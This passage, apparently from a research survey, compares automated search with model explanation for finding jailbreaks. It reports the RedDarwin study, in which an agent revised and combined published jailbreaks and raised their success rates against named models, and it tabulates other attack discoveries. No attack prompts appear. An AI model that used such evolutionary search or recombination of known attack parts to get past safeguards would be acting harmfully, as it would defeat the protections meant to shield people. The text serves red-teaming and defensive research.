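*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for attacks using only the target model's replies. It turned 47 published jailbreaks into programs that an agent could edit. The agent revised single attacks, combined pairs and proposed new ones, keeping those that improved on their predecessors. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One attack rose from 0.5% to 60.5% with its basic idea unchanged.

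The team then tested the best attacks of each kind on new requests and on three models that had not been used to develop the attacks. The table gives averages calculated from the published results.

| Kind of attack | Attacks tested | Success on the development models | Success on new requests and new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5 | 50% | 37% |
| Revised | 5 | 85% | 66% |
| Combined | 3 | 98% | 72% |
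| New | 3 | 97% | 55% |

The new attacks did as well as the combined ones on the models used to develop them, but transferred less well to other models. With only three attacks of each kind, the difference could be chance. "New" is also a loose term, because the agent could see the whole collection when it proposed these attacks, and the team didn't show that the attacks exploit new weaknesses.

In a further test, the agent could adapt its attacks to each target but could send only ten messages per request. It eventually succeeded on all 50 requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of them against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. In July, FAR.AI had reported that none of its attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. The results may not conflict, because the two teams used different requests, and companies protect some subjects much more heavily than others.

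The library helped here too. An agent running on Kimi K3 succeeded with 5 of 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash when it had no library, 10 when it had the published attacks and 15 when it also had the evolved ones.

### If new attacks reuse old parts

Both studies suggest that many future attacks will mostly combine parts that researchers already know. This is encouraging for people who want to explain attacks, because one repair could then stop many combinations. Ma and colleagues cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper that splits jailbreaks into reusable parts to describe unseen jailbreaks.

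Their results also support the familiar objection to patches, since an attack that almost always failed worked again after some changes that kept the same idea.

But knowing the parts doesn't tell anyone which combinations will work. Ma and colleagues divided their 65 successful attacks into 364 distinct parts and found that the parts used most often didn't consistently belong to the strongest attacks. The original 47 jailbreaks alone make

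47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081

possible pairs, and 16,215 possible groups of three. A forecast that some of them will succeed is almost certainly true and almost useless. A program can simply try them, and it needn't try them all. RedDarwin chose which attacks to combine by how well their earlier combinations had done, which requires no theory of why they worked.

Many of the 364 parts may exploit the same weakness. A good explanation could group them by weakness and reduce the number of combinations worth trying. This would be a practical way for explanation to speed up search, but neither team tested it.

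Recombination is least likely to find an attack unlike anything in the library. The two best agents in *Claudini* came from different companies but settled on the same idea, and the researchers suspect both got stuck at the same point. Explanation should be better at finding such attacks, like the written words that fooled CLIP, but there are very few examples.

### Novelty, access, cost and repair

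The table applies the same questions to the strongest cases on each side, including three from earlier in the story.

| Discovery | Found by | New class of attack? | Access used | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written words fool CLIP | Reasoning from an ability | Apparently | Developer's own model | Larger versions held back, perhaps for other reasons |
| Tokens that break GPT models | Examining embeddings | A new failure, not a jailbreak | Open models, then chat | Apparently within weeks |
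| Attacks on ChatGPT Atlas | Automated search | According to OpenAI | Agent's private reasoning | Retraining and new safeguards |
| *Claudini* | Automated search | No | Weights | Not part of the study |
| *RedDarwin* | Automated search | Not shown | Replies only | Not part of the study |

Search has produced far more working attacks than explanation, and lately it has produced them faster. Explanation has the stronger claim to having found a new class of attack, though that case dates from 2021 and may have relied little on understanding the model's internals. Search also led to the best-documented repair, mainly because OpenAI was attacking its own product and could retrain it immediately.

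Costs are hard to compare because few teams publish them. Zhong and colleagues spent about $600 on an agent that tried 78 ways to improve on relevance patching, and it gained one or two points. Search can be cheap for a single model, but teams have to repeat some of it for new models and safeguards. They wouldn't have to repeat the work of finding an explanation that applied to many models, but explanations of jailbreaks have often differed from one model to the next.

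The published record probably makes search look better than it is, because failed searches seldom appear in it, whereas several of the studies here report in detail that internal tools didn't help. The agents' libraries also contain years of human thought about why models fail, so their success doesn't show how well search works without explanation.

A fairer contest would give two groups of agents the same model, the same budget and the same library of attacks, with one class of attack removed from the library. Only one group would get tools for inspecting the model's internals. The first group to rediscover the missing class would win. The agents' training data may include descriptions of that class, so the researchers would have to choose one that was unpublished when the agents' training ended.
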